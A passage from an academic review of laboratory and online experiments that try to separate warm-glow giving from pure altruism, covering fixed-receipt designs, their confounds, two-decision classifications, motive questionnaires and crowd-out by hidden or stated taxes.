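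In Andreoni's model, the total G is now fixed, so warm glow is the only remaining reason to give. The first-order condition becomes ∂U/∂x = ∂U/∂g. With the Cobb-Douglas function, a donor gives the fraction β/(1 − α) of her money. Someone with α = 0.40 and β = 0.10 would give a sixth, or $1.67 out of $10. The weights that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated for their Pittsburgh students as a group imply a gift of only about 5 per cent.

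Crumpler and Grossman point out that a student who gives nothing may still value the warm glow of giving, but less than she values the money.

### Who gave

In six sessions, 144 students made this decision. Afterwards, a survey asked them how much the charity would have received in total if they had passed $5 (or $6 in the last session, where both sums were $15 instead of $10). Of the 142 who answered, 102 got it right, and the main results are for these students. Fifty-eight of them, or 56.9 per cent, gave something. The average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 20.8 per cent of the endowment. Keeping everything was by far the most common choice, but small clusters of students gave about half or nearly all of their money.

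For comparison, Crumpler and Grossman cite three earlier studies in which gifts did increase what a charity received, and people gave 30 to 49 per cent of their money. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and procedures. Crumpler and Grossman conclude that warm glow motivates a substantial share of giving, at least in the laboratory.

From the third session on, students had to answer two questions on the decision form before choosing. If Sarah passes $4 of her $10, how much will her charity receive, and how much will she earn? Fewer people gave in these sessions:

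| | Sessions 1 and 2, no quiz | Sessions 3 to 6, quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the rules, by the later survey | 55% | 78% |
| Gave something, among those who understood | 77% | 51% |
| Average gift, among those who understood | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Average gift of those who gave | about 25% | about 41% |

The fall from 77 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that a good deal of the earlier giving came from confusion, because the quiz was not the only change. In the first two sessions, students could give up their anonymity and have their names listed in the letter sent with the cheque, which may have encouraged a few to give. The 77 per cent is also based on only 22 people, and the difference between sessions was not significant once the researchers controlled for the students' characteristics, the charity they chose and the size of the endowment.

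A smaller share of students gave in the later sessions, but those who did gave more, so the average gift did not fall. If the quiz discouraged anyone, it was probably people who would have made token gifts.

### Confusion, obedience and saving the researchers money

Confusion is a particular danger in this design because, as in many public goods games, mistakes can only look like generosity. A student who thinks her dollar will add to the charity's total may give out of pure altruism. The survey question should identify most such students, but they answered it after deciding how much to give, so it may miss those who worked out the rules only then. Including the confused students made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that they behaved much like the rest.

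Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, ran a stricter replication online with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants could continue only if they answered every question on a quiz about the rules correctly within two attempts. In the version closest to the original, 51.8 per cent of 309 people gave, though their average gift was only 25 cents out of $2, or 12.5 per cent.

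Even this quiz may not have removed all the confusion. People who scored high on conscientiousness gave less often, and Grossman and Levy suggest they may have understood better that giving in the experiment was a poor way to help. When all 960 participants explained their choices, 199 of the explanations were classified as altruistic reasons or support for the charity. Some of these people may have meant only that they liked the charity. Others may have passed the quiz and then decided as they would about any donation, without thinking about the rule again.

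Obedience is harder to rule out. When a researcher hands a student $10, shows her a list of good causes and asks how much she wants to pass on, she may conclude that the researcher expects her to pass something. The quiz might reinforce this impression, since Sarah passes $4 in it, but Crumpler and Grossman thought it could also reduce giving by drawing attention to the fact that a gift changes nothing. Other students may give less because they want to get as much money as they can from the researchers.

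*Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, a 2015 review, considers obedience unlikely because the procedure was double-blind.<br>

*Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* also notes that people give similar amounts in dictator games when no experimenter is present, and Grossman and Levy's online participants gave without a researcher in the room. The dictator-game evidence is limited here because, although secrecy removes the fear of disapproval, a person filling in a form can still do what she thinks is expected of her. Crumpler and Grossman compare this motive to giving to a charity simply because someone asked.

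A third possibility is that students gave to save the researchers money. If a student keeps her $10, the researchers pay out $20, half to her and half to the charity. If she passes $4 to the charity, they pay out only $16, so she has in effect returned $4 to them. A student who felt grateful for the $10, or thought the university should not waste its funds, would have a reason to give even without a warm glow.

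A student might also give out of altruism if she doubted that the researchers would pay their share and suspected that the charity would get only what she passed. In the survey, most students said they believed that the money they passed would reach the charity, but there was no question about the researchers' money. The monitor watched the cheques go into the post, which should have reassured most of them.

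### Giving to the experimenter

Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving*, tested the idea that people give to save the researchers money. At the University of Southampton, they asked each participant to divide £10 three times, in random order. In one case, the recipient was the experimenters. In another, it was a charity that would receive exactly £10 whatever the participant passed, as in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment. In the third, it was a charity that would receive only what the participant passed. A draw at the end determined which decision counted.

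Of the 238 participants, 133 answered every question about the rules correctly. Tonin and Vlassopoulos also kept people who had made mistakes about the fixed-receipt decision but knew that the charity would get £10, which brought the sample to 196. The results were very similar for the 133 alone. The table gives the average gift according to when people made each decision.

| Recipient | Made first | Made second | Made third |
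|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters | £2.57 | £1.38 | £1.22 |
| Charity with fixed receipts | £2.80 | £1.62 | £1.14 |
| Charity without fixed receipts | £4.79 | £4.17 | £3.80 |

People gave almost as much to the experimenters as to the charity when its receipts were fixed. Over all three positions, people gave an average of £1.74 to the experimenters and £1.82 to the charity, and 45 and 43 per cent, respectively, gave something. One participant explained a gift to the charity by writing, "I wanted to help the uni save some money".

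Similar averages do not prove that the motives were the same. Someone who enjoys handing over money may enjoy it whoever receives it, so gifts to the experimenters could also come from warm glow. The comparison is also imprecise when limited to first decisions, which earlier choices could not have affected. Calculated from the reported standard deviations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 84p more for the experimenters to £1.30 more for the charity.

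### Putting bounds on warm glow and altruism

The sixty people who made the fixed-receipt decision first gave £2.80 on average, or 28 per cent of the £10. Concern for the experimenters could only have raised this figure, so Tonin and Vlassopoulos treated it as an upper bound on warm glow.

For the lower bound, they divided these 60 people according to what they gave in that decision and in the one that benefited the experimenters:

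- Twenty-seven gave nothing to the charity with fixed receipts, so their giving from warm glow was zero.
- Twelve gave to this charity but not to the experimenters. The researchers reasoned that these people did not care about saving them money, and counted their whole gift, £4.04 on average, as warm glow.
- Twenty-one gave to both. Their average gift to the charity was £5.70, which might combine warm glow with a wish to save the experimenters money.

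The researchers assumed that the 21 people in the last group felt at least as much warm glow as the 12 who gave only to the charity. They therefore replaced the £5.70 with £4.04. If 33 of the 60 people give £4.04 and the rest give nothing, the average gift is £2.22, or 22 per cent of the endowment.

Another 68 people started with the decision in which the charity's receipts were not fixed. They gave £4.79, or 48 per cent. Subtracting either 28 or 22 per cent from this gives a range of 20 to 26 per cent for pure altruism. On these figures, warm glow and pure altruism were about equally important.

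These ranges are narrower than the evidence allows. The lower bound for warm glow depends on the gifts of 12 people, and its standard error is 64p, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about £1 to £3.50. It also depends on the assumption about the 21 people who gave to both recipients. Tonin and Vlassopoulos defend this assumption on the grounds that such people were generally more generous. Across the whole sample, they gave £5.56 to the charity without fixed receipts, compared with £3.33 for those who gave to the charity with fixed receipts but not to the experimenters. But they might have been more generous because they were more altruistic. If the 21 felt no warm glow and gave only to save the university money, the lower bound would be 81p, or 8 per cent.

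Another problem with subtracting one gift from another is that the effects of the two motives do not add up. The donor with α = 0.40 and β = 0.10 gives £5 if she has £10 and the charity gets nothing from anyone else. If the charity's receipts are fixed, she gives £1.67, so subtraction attributes £3.33 to altruism and the remaining third of her gift to warm glow. But if she kept her altruism and lost her warm glow, she would still give £4.44. By this measure, warm glow adds only 56p, or a ninth of the same gift. The answers differ because the more she gives, the more she values the consumption she gives up with each extra pound, and because a motive adds less to her gift when she already has another.

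The 2014 journal version of the study is more critical of the fixed-receipt design than the 2011 version. In the 2011 abstract, Tonin and Vlassopoulos wrote that the design provides an "upper bound estimate" of warm glow. In the abstract of the 2014 paper, *An experimental investigation of intrinsic motivations for giving*, they wrote that it "does not provide a clean test of warm glow motivation". The results support this criticism for any single gift, since nobody can tell from one gift whether the giver was thinking of herself or of the researchers' budget. They do not show that warm glow was absent, and both versions include bounds on its size.

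The result may not even be an upper bound on warm glow. Crumpler and Grossman note that their design also removes the wish to make a difference, which Duncan named "impact philanthropy" in 2004. If people feel warm glow mainly when their gift does some good, the fixed-receipt design will understate the warm glow in everyday giving.

### Why gifts fell from one decision to the next

Average gifts fell with each later decision, whoever the recipient was. Tonin and Vlassopoulos took this as separate evidence of warm glow. They reasoned that an altruist should treat each decision as if it were the only one, because her gift does good and costs her money only if the draw selects that decision. But someone who gives to think of herself as generous may get that satisfaction as soon as she decides. She then needs less of it from the second decision because she already got some from the first.

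They set this out for a person who makes the same decision twice and knows that only one of the two will count:

First decision: v(g₁) + ½[c(x₁) + a(G₁)]

Second decision: v(g₂ + kg₁) + ½[c(x₂) + a(G₂)]

Here c is the value of her own consumption, a is the value she places on the charity's total, and v is warm glow. Consumption and the charity's total are multiplied by one half because each decision has an even chance of counting. Warm glow is not, because she feels it either way. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the first gift that still satisfies her when she makes the second decision. Without v, the two lines are the same, so she gives the same amount both times. With v, and with k above zero, the first gift reduces the value of giving again, so the second gift is smaller. (If she thinks ahead while making the first decision, this result is certain only when k is small.)

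Gifts fell from first to third position by 59 per cent for the charity with fixed receipts, 52 per cent for the experimenters and 21 per cent for the charity without fixed receipts. Tonin and Vlassopoulos considered whether people were learning that some recipients were more deserving than others. This could explain why people gave less to the experimenters once they knew that charities were available. But gifts to charities should then have risen once people knew that the alternative was the experimenters, and those gifts fell too.

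Other explanations are possible. People may have had a rough idea of how much they ought to give in the whole session, and felt they had done their share after the first decision. This is close to satiated warm glow, but it could also come from a sense of duty to the cause. Also, someone who had just made a gift that helped a charity would be more likely to notice that a gift to a charity with fixed receipts made no difference. That would make fixed-receipt gifts fall over the sequence without any satiation. It would not explain why gifts to the charity without fixed receipts also fell, but the evidence for that fall is the weakest. The drop from £4.79 to £3.80 had a one-sided p-value of 0.037, so a two-sided test would not reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

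If Tonin and Vlassopoulos are right, drawing one decision at random also lowers the expected cost of warm glow. A participant who passes £3 gets the full satisfaction of deciding to give it but has only a one in three chance of losing the money. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the donor would pass £3.75 to a charity with fixed receipts, compared with £1.67 if the decision were certain to count. Tonin and Vlassopoulos suggest that this may be why their participants gave more in the first decision (28 per cent) than Crumpler and Grossman's did (about 20 per cent).

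Crumpler and Grossman's own sessions offer little support for this. The first three sessions were the first half of a two-part experiment, and the researchers paid students for only one half, drawn at random. Students in the first two sessions therefore all had an even chance of keeping their money whatever they wrote. They gave slightly less on average than students in the later sessions, most of whom were certain to be paid for the decision. This is only weak evidence, because the quiz and the option to be named also differed between these sessions.

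Random payment can also change Tonin and Vlassopoulos's estimate of altruism, though they expected it not to. With a one in three chance of payment, the donor in the example gives £5.83 to the charity without fixed receipts. The difference between her two gifts, which is meant to measure altruism, shrinks from £3.33 to £2.08 although her tastes have not changed.

### Earned money and the option to take

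Luccasen and Grossman (2017), in *Warm-Glow Giving*, tested whether earning the money affects giving when people have no altruistic reason to donate. People gave more when they had earned the money. If students gave because they felt they owed the researchers something for a windfall, they would have given less. The abstract suggests that giving away earned money is more satisfying than giving away the same amount from a windfall.

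Luccasen and Grossman also let some participants take money from the charity. An early version of the work, *A robust test of warm glow giving and spiteful pleasure* (2013), describes rules that gave a pure altruist no reason to give or take. Very few people took anything. People gave less when they could also take, but they still gave a significant amount.

Ferguson and Flynn (2016), in *Moral relativism as a disconnect between behavioural and experienced warm glow*, found a larger drop. They tested 74 students at the University of Nottingham one at a time. Each student got £2 in 20p coins and an envelope containing another £2 for a charity of the student's choice. Half the students could only add coins to the envelope. For each coin a student added, the researchers removed one of their own, so the charity always got £2. In this group, 54 per cent gave something, and the average gift was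 27 per cent of the student's £2. The other half could also take coins out, and the charity then lost whatever they took. Only one student took any, but the share who gave fell to 27 per cent and the average gift to 12 per cent.

This result counts against the idea that people give only to save the researchers money. Each coin passed to the charity saved the researchers 20p in both groups, yet half as many students gave when they could also take. The result fits better with obedience, because offering people a chance to take from a charity changes what the researcher seems to expect. Another explanation is that people tend to avoid the ends of a range. Giving nothing was the lowest option in one group and the middle option in the other, where 70 per cent of students chose it.

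Ferguson and Flynn prefer a third explanation, that people judge an action against the worst thing they could have done. A student who could have taken money from the charity can feel good about not taking it, and so has less need to give. They support this with the students' reports of how good they felt. Whichever explanation is right, 27 per cent cannot be the amount of warm glow that students bring to the laboratory, because offering them a different set of options cuts it by more than half.

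The effect of earned money also looks less dependable in more recent work. In *The effect of earned endowments and tangible money on charitable giving* (Luccasen and Grossman, 2026), participants could give to a charity or take from it. Those who handled actual money gave less and were more likely to take. Earning the money reduced giving among participants who handled it but had no significant effect among the others.

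### How well the result replicates

About half of participants give in nearly every study that fixes what the charity receives and offers no option to take:

| Study | People | Endowment | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crumpler and Grossman | 102 | $10 or $15 | 57% | 21% |
| Tonin and Vlassopoulos, first decision | 60 | £10 | 55% | 28% |
| Ferguson and Flynn, no option to take | 37 | £2 | 54% | 27% |
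| Grossman and Levy, no one watching | 309 | $2 | 52% | 12.5% |

In the largest study of this kind, *The price elasticity of warm-glow giving*, Gandullia surveyed 1,655 people online and classed 881 of them, or 53 per cent, as warm-glow donors. Grossman and Levy put the share at 40 to 60 per cent across laboratory and online replications.

The basic finding therefore replicates, including with strict quizzes and with no researcher present. But replication cannot identify the motive, because studies that copy the procedure also copy its confounds. In Southampton, 54 per cent of those who were first asked to give to the experimenters did so, almost the same share as gave to charities with fixed receipts. The average gift also varies by more than a factor of two, so 20 per cent should not be taken as a general measure of warm glow.

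### What a sound fixed-receipt study needs

Participants should pass a test of the rules before they decide, and its examples should include people who give nothing. Researchers should explain any mistakes to participants and report results with and without those who made them. It is also worth asking participants whether they believe the charity will get its full sum, since those who doubt it have an altruistic reason to give.

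The money that a gift saves should not go back to the researchers. An outside foundation could pay the charity, but then participants might want to save the foundation money. Researchers could instead destroy what they save. Frank (1998), in *Good news for experimenters*, found that it made no difference in an ultimatum game whether he burnt or kept the money that participants failed to earn. This is mildly reassuring, but people who reject an offer in an ultimatum game are probably thinking about the other player, and someone deciding whether to give to a charity may think more about the researcher. Running the same comparison with a charity whose receipts are fixed would test whether participants' giving depends on what happens to the money saved.

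Each person should make one decision that is certain to count. If researchers need several decisions from each person, they should randomise the order and report the first decision separately. They should also randomly assign some people to a version in which gifts do increase what the charity gets, so that they can compare the results with ordinary giving in the same population and at the same stakes. Some participants should have the option to take, since the amount people give depends heavily on their other options.

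Such a study would need far more people than most of these experiments had. If gifts varied as much as they did in Southampton, it would need about 400 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60p difference between gifts to the experimenters and gifts to a charity with fixed receipts. Tonin and Vlassopoulos had groups of 68 and 60.

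## Classifying individual givers with two successive decisions

A gift to a charity whose receipts are fixed cannot show whether the giver also cares about the cause. Gangadharan, Grossman and colleagues (2018), in *Paternalistic giving*, therefore added a second decision, in which the gift can change how much the charity receives. Participants do not know about the second decision when they make the first. If they did, an impure altruist would save money for the second gift, and her warm glow would look weaker than it is.

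A person who gives in neither decision is a non-donor. One who gives only in the first is a warm-glow giver, one who gives only in the second is a pure altruist, and one who gives in both is an impure altruist.

Gangadharan and her co-authors tested whether a donor's motive affects her preference for giving cash or giving in kind. All types of donors preferred giving in kind, but this preference was significantly weaker among warm-glow givers. This suggests that the two decisions identify a real difference between people, since a donor who doesn't care what her gift achieves has little reason to control how the recipient uses it.

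### How many people of each type

*Deconstructing Giving*, an earlier working paper by three of the same researchers (Gangadharan, Grossman and Jones, 2014), classified 30 of 115 donors as pure altruists, 36 as impure altruists and at most 17 as motivated purely by warm glow. Gandullia, Lezzi and Parciasepe repeated the two-decision task on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2020, and Chan and colleagues used their version in 2023 with 357 people from Prolific, a similar website.

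Each person had 100 points, worth a penny each, and picked one of five large charities. The researchers promised to top up the first gift so that the charity would get exactly 100 points. Participants then learned that they could give some of their remaining points in addition to those 100. The last column of the table leaves out people who had no points left after the first gift.

| First gift | Second gift | Type | Share of all 357 | Share of the 274 with points left |
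|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Non-donor | 6% | 8% |
| Some | None | Warm-glow giver | 36% | 17% |
| None | Some | Pure altruist | 9% | 12% |
| Some | Some | Impure altruist | 48% | 63% |

The two columns differ because 83 people gave all 100 points the first time. They count as warm-glow givers under the rule and make up nearly two-thirds of that group, but they never had the chance to make a gift that would help the charity. Some of them may have cared about the charity as much as anyone in the study.

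About 85 per cent of participants gave something the first time, compared with roughly half in most other studies with fixed receipts. This may be partly because only £1 was at stake. Some participants may also have been confused, as the paper describes no test of whether they understood the top-up rule, and the median participant finished the whole survey in just over three minutes.

### From two gifts to two weights

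Under the four types, someone who gives 1 point and then 60 falls in the same group as someone who gives 60 and then 1. To tell such people apart, Chan and colleagues assumed that everyone's utility function has the Cobb-Douglas form that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used, and calculated each person's α and β from her two gifts.

Call the gifts g₁ and g₂. The first decision has fixed receipts, so the function predicts the same share of her money as before:

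g₁ = 100β/(1 − α)

In the second decision, the charity's total is 100 + g₂. Chan and colleagues assume that the first gift has already given her all the warm glow she will get, so only altruism can justify giving more:

(1 − α − β)/(100 − g₁ − g₂) = α/(100 + g₂)

The two equations have two unknowns, and solving them gives

α = (100 − g₁)(100 + g₂)/D

β = g₁(100 − g₁ − g₂)/D

where D = 20,000 − g₁(200 + g₂).

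If someone gives 20 points and then 30, D is 15,400, so α is 80 × 130/15,400, or about 0.675, and β is 20 × 50/15,400, or about 0.065. The remaining 0.26 is the weight on her own consumption.

These formulas never give an α below one half, so Chan and colleagues rescale the weights to run from 0 to 1, replacing α with 2α − 1 and β with 2β. In the example, the new values are about 0.351 and 0.130. Her relative altruism score is the altruism weight divided by the sum of the two weights, 0.351/(0.351 + 0.130), or about 0.73.

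The stretching keeps people in the same order on each weight, which is why Chan and colleagues describe it as harmless, but it can change their order on the score, which is a ratio. Without the stretching, the woman in the example would score 0.91, and someone who gave 5 points and then 5 more would score 0.96. With it, the second person's score falls to 0.52. The choice of scale therefore determines which of them counts as more altruistic.

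It also affects comparisons with other studies. A person with the Pittsburgh students' weights, α = 0.594 and β = 0.021, would give about 5 points in the first decision and 18 in the second. Her score would be 0.82, whereas Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues calculate that altruism makes up 97 per cent of the two weights combined.

### What a second gift of nothing means

If someone gives the first time and not the second, the formulas set α at exactly one half, which the stretching turns into zero. They treat her second gift of zero as her ideal amount, so that she would have given something if she had been slightly more altruistic. But she could not give less than zero, so her α may be anywhere between zero and one half.

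The threshold is high because the charity already has 100 points when she makes the second decision. Another point for the charity is worth α/100 to her. If she chose her first gift optimally, another point for herself is worth (1 − α)/100, whatever her β. So she gives again only if α is more than one half.

Under these assumptions, the impure altruist from the earlier examples, with α = 0.40 and β = 0.10, would give about 17 points in the first decision and nothing in the second. The rule would class her as a warm-glow giver, although she cares four times as much about the charity's total as about her own gift. The pure altruist with α = 0.50 would give nothing in either decision, and the rule would class her as a non-donor.

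The result changes if the second gift also adds to her warm glow, as in Andreoni's model, where utility depends on everything she gives. She would then have stopped her first gift when the warm glow from another dollar was just worth the dollar. In the second decision, the same dollar would also help the charity, so she gives more if she has any altruism at all. The woman with α = 0.40 and β = 0.10 would add about 12 points, and the rule would correctly class her as an impure altruist. Under this assumption, the four types are more accurate, but Chan and colleagues' formulas for the weights are wrong because they attribute the whole second gift to altruism.

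Chan and colleagues defend their assumption by citing a check from the 2018 experiment, in which 18 people who took no part in the main sessions faced the fixed-receipt decision twice. Some gave the first time, but nobody gave again. The sample is very small. Even if 15 per cent of people would give again, a group of 18 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

The check also cannot show which version of the model is right, because both predict that nobody will give again. Either the first gift uses up all warm glow or, as in Andreoni's model, each person has already given as much as she wanted to for the sake of warm glow, and the second gift does the charity no good. The check is, however, evidence against a third possibility, that each new request produces new warm glow. Tonin and Vlassopoulos did find that people kept giving in later decisions, but only one of the decisions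 would count, so participants were not adding to a gift they had already made.

### People without a score

Chan and colleagues could not calculate a score for 52 per cent of their participants. Twenty-two people gave nothing, so their choices contain no information about the balance between the two motives. Another 164 ended up giving all their points, and might have given more if they had more to give. In two companion studies, the researchers could not score 43 and 31 per cent of participants.

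Women were more likely than men to be in the half of participants without scores, because 59 per cent of women gave everything, compared with 38 per cent of men. The researchers could score 39 per cent of women and 54 per cent of men. In the full sample, women gave an average of 81 points and men gave 68, but among people with scores the averages were 58 and 57. A researcher who looked only at the scored participants would miss a clear difference in generosity, so Chan and colleagues recommend using the score alongside the four types, not in place of them.

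### Asking people about their motives

Asking people why they give would be much cheaper. Carpenter devised a question for this in his study of a fundraiser. Respondents think of the last time they gave to charity and say what mattered most to them: the total that everyone gave, the amount they gave themselves, or something else. In Chan and colleagues' study, 37 per cent chose the total, 23 per cent their own gift and 40 per cent something else.

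Chan and colleagues took the answers as support for their score, because people who chose the total had higher scores than everyone else (p = 0.003). But most of this difference came from the people who chose "something else". The comparison relevant to warm glow is between those who chose the total and those who chose their own gift, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The agreement was also concentrated at one extreme, among the 21 people with a score of exactly 1. Of these, 15 chose the total, compared with 36 per cent of the other 150.

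Carpenter's question did less well in a direct test with real money. In *A behaviorally validated warm glow questionnaire*, Carpenter, Lyford and Zhang (2024) recruited 310 people, chosen to represent the United States. Each made two decisions about a $2 bonus, one with the charity's receipts fixed and one in which the gift added to them. A random draw decided which one counted. Participants also answered a slightly reworded version of the question. Saying that one's own gift mattered most correlated at only 0.05 with the size of the fixed-receipt gift, and at 0.08 with whether a person gave at all. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero, although Carpenter had earlier found that the answer predicted such gifts.

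Describing the experiment and asking people what they would do in it worked much better. The hypothetical gift, out of an imaginary $100, correlated at 0.64 with the real one. Together with two similar questions, about a bonus at work and a lottery win, it accounted for more than half of the variation in real gifts. People may have matched their answers partly to be consistent, since they answered everything in one survey that took eight minutes on average. Carpenter and colleagues placed the other questions in between to reduce this effect. But a questionnaire chosen to predict fixed-receipt gifts will also predict any part of them that comes from obedience or confusion.

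The weak result for Carpenter's question also matters for another measure that relies on the question. Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue (2023), in *Using willingness to pay to measure the strength of altruistic motives*, asked participants whether they wanted to make a donation with only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the charity, then let them pay to raise that chance. The reasoning is that a donor gets her warm glow from deciding to give, so she will pay to raise the chance only if she cares whether the money arrives. People whose answers to Carpenter's question were altruistic were more likely to pay, and paid more on average, than those who said warm glow was their main motive.

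This procedure measures altruism directly and on a continuous scale, but it leaves out people who do not donate at the first step. They made up about 40 per cent of participants, compared with 6 per cent in Chan and colleagues' study. A person who cares only about results has little reason to make a gift that will probably never arrive, so the first step may exclude some of the strongest altruists. Paying to make a donation more certain is also generous, and could itself bring some warm glow.

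### Why the estimates disagree

The Cobb-Douglas function can put results from different designs on the same scale. A donor gives a share β/(1 − α) of her money when the charity's receipts are fixed, and a share α + β when the charity gets nothing from anyone else. The average gifts in these two situations therefore imply values for the weights α and β. The first row of the table uses estimated weights to predict gifts, while the other two rows use gifts to calculate the weights.

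| Study | Recipient | Ordinary gift | Gift with fixed receipts | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues | One child | 62% | 5% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Tonin and Vlassopoulos, first decisions | A charity | 48% | 28% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Carpenter and colleagues | A large charity | 36% | 27.5% | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Altruism has almost thirty times the weight of warm glow in the first row and half its weight in the last. Crumpler and Grossman's students, who gave about 20 per cent with fixed receipts, also gave four times as much as the Pittsburgh weights predict. With the same α, β would have to be about 0.08 to predict a gift that large. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the p-value for β suggests that it could plausibly be as high as 0.04, and that would predict a gift of only about 10 per cent.

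Differences between people could account for much more. The 5 per cent prediction assumes that all the Pittsburgh students have the same tastes, but eight of them gave purely from warm glow and donated about half their money. According to the model, they would give just as much if receipts were fixed. Their gifts alone would average 5 per cent of the endowment across the 78 students with individual weights.

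The 33 impure altruists would add to this. On average, warm glow made up about a quarter of their combined weight on altruism and warm glow. A donor with that average share, and the group estimate for the weight on her own consumption, would give 29 per cent. If all 33 did so, the average for the 78 students would be between 17 and 18 per cent. The actual figure would probably be lower, because the donors' shares differ and gifts rise less and less as warm glow's share grows. But a few people with strong warm glow can produce a sizeable average gift even when the typical person has almost none.

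The observed 20 per cent may also overstate warm glow, since some of it may come from obedience or a wish to save the researchers money. In the last two rows of the table, the random draw between decisions may also have raised the apparent β by lowering the expected cost of getting warm glow.

The assumed function is another possible cause. It predicts that everyone with the Pittsburgh weights will give 5 per cent of their money, but 43 per cent of Crumpler and Grossman's students gave nothing and the others gave more than a third on average. The Pittsburgh estimate also depends on how students adjusted gifts of around $20. If most warm glow comes from the first few dollars, those adjustments would reveal little of it.

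The amounts seem to support this idea. Five per cent of the Pittsburgh students' $40 is about $2, and Crumpler and Grossman's students also gave about $2, mostly out of $10. The two results would agree if $2 were enough to satisfy most people. But Carpenter and colleagues' participants gave 55 cents when they had only $2, so the amount that satisfies people must depend partly on how much they have.

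The choice of recipient probably explains much of the difference in α. The Pittsburgh students knew exactly what their child would get, whereas the calculations for the other two studies assume that donors ignored the charity's other income. If donors to a large charity were thinking of its real budget, another dollar would hardly change the total, so the function would predict almost the same gift with and without fixed receipts, even for someone with a high α. The 17-cent difference between the two gifts in Carpenter and colleagues' study is therefore compatible with much stronger altruism than the 0.12 in the table.

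## Hiding from givers where money comes from or what it achieves

In fixed-receipt experiments, researchers tell participants exactly where the charity's money comes from and that their gifts will not increase the total. Donors outside the laboratory usually know less. A taxpayer may not realise that her taxes already support a charity, and someone who sends $50 overseas rarely finds out what it bought. A pure altruist wants to know what her money achieves but doesn't care who else paid, so experimenters can learn about motives by changing what people know about where the money comes from and what it achieves.

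### A hidden tax and a stated one

Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) used the same starting splits as Bolton and Katok, but with a charity in place of the fellow student. Each participant chose a charity from a list. Some started with $18 while the charity had $2, and others started with $15 while the charity had $5. Each participant then decided once how much more, if anything, to give the charity.

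The researchers described these splits in two ways. Some participants learned only how much money they and the charity had. Others learned that they had started with $20 and that a tax had taken $2 or $5 of it for their chosen charity. Crowd-out was close to zero among participants who weren't told about the tax, so those with $15 gave about as much as those with $18. It was nearly 100 per cent among participants who were told.

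Pure altruism predicts complete crowd-out in both cases, because participants could always see how much they and the charity had. The result for the stated tax fits this prediction, but the one for the hidden tax does not. Crumpler and Grossman explain how warm glow could account for both results. Someone who doesn't know she has paid a tax gets no satisfaction from it, so she has to give if she wants any. But someone who knows that $5 of her money has gone to the charity already has some of the satisfaction she would get from giving.

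Suppose a woman with pure warm glow likes to give away 30 per cent of her money, and a tax takes either $2 or $5 of her $20 for the charity. If the tax is hidden, she gives $5.40 of the remaining $18 or $4.50 of the remaining $15. Her gift falls by 90 cents when the tax rises by $3, so crowd-out is 30 per cent. If she knows about the tax and counts it as her own gift, she wants to give $6 of the original $20 in total. She adds $4 to the $2 tax or $1 to the $5 tax, so crowd-out is complete.

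This explanation needs a strong premise. If a dollar of tax gave her only half as much warm glow as a dollar she chose to give, her gifts would be $4.70 and $2.75, a crowd-out of 65 per cent. To get close to 100 per cent, she must find a compulsory payment almost as satisfying as a voluntary one. (Neuroscientists have looked for such satisfaction by scanning people's brains during compulsory transfers to charity.)

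The premise also conflicts with the reason economists adopted warm glow. In Andreoni's model, crowd-out is incomplete because paying a tax is not as satisfying as giving, and Bolton and Katok likewise treated public money as an imperfect substitute for a voluntary gift. If the two are equally satisfying, taxes should crowd out giving dollar for dollar among people who know what their taxes pay for. Low crowd-out in the field would then depend on taxpayers not connecting their taxes with the causes they fund.

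The results also have an explanation without warm glow. Suppose someone believes that a charity should get 30 per cent of the money available. If she hears that she started with $20, she wants the charity to end up with $6, so she adds $4 or $1 to the $2 or $5 it already has. If she hears only that she has $18 or $15, she may treat that as the total and give $5.40 or $4.50. She gives the same amounts as the woman with warm glow, but she cares about the charity's share. This is close to Konow's view that people have beliefs about the right gift in each situation.

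The word "tax" may also have annoyed people, and a $5 tax may have annoyed them more than a $2 one, though it would be a coincidence if annoyance lowered gifts by almost exactly the extra $3. Or participants may have felt that they had already paid their share. One could call that feeling warm glow, but it would not come from an act of giving. A further experiment could tell people that the charity's $5 came from a tax on someone else. Participants who had given less because they felt they had already paid should then give more, whereas those following a rule about the charity's share of the whole sum should give the same amount.

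Hiding the source of the money does not always prevent crowd-out. The Pittsburgh students heard nothing about a tax, yet crowd-out was 94 per cent when the foundation gave little. Each student saw six budgets and was the only donor for one child, so they had good reason to notice what the child already had. Eckel and colleagues' participants made a single decision, and a few dollars are trivial to most charities, so some may have ignored the charity's starting sum. A pure altruist who ignored it would cut her gift only because she had less money, which would also produce low crowd-out.

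### Dividing a gift between charities

Some donors know their money would do more good elsewhere and still do not move it. Null (2011), in *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving*, asked more than 200 donors to divide money between similar charities. According to an earlier version of the paper, they were members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California's East Bay. Each member divided $100 of research money between their club and a group of three development charities: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. The members then decided several times how to split the charities' share among the three. At each session, a draw picked one decision by one member to be carried out.

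Null varied each charity's matching rate, as a stand-in for how much good a dollar does there. When every charity got an extra $1 per dollar given, 70 per cent of the members gave to all three. Null then changed the rates to 50 cents, $1 and $1.50. A donor who still split $60 equally would bring in $60 of matching funds, compared with $90 if she gave it all to the charity with the highest rate.

Only 14 of the 205 members moved all their money to the charity with the highest matching rate among those they supported. Another 62 moved some of their money towards a higher rate, 23 moved some towards a lower one, and 44 changed nothing. Null left out those 44 when adding up the matching funds members gave up, since some of them may have been confused. The others gave up matching funds worth about a quarter of their gifts.

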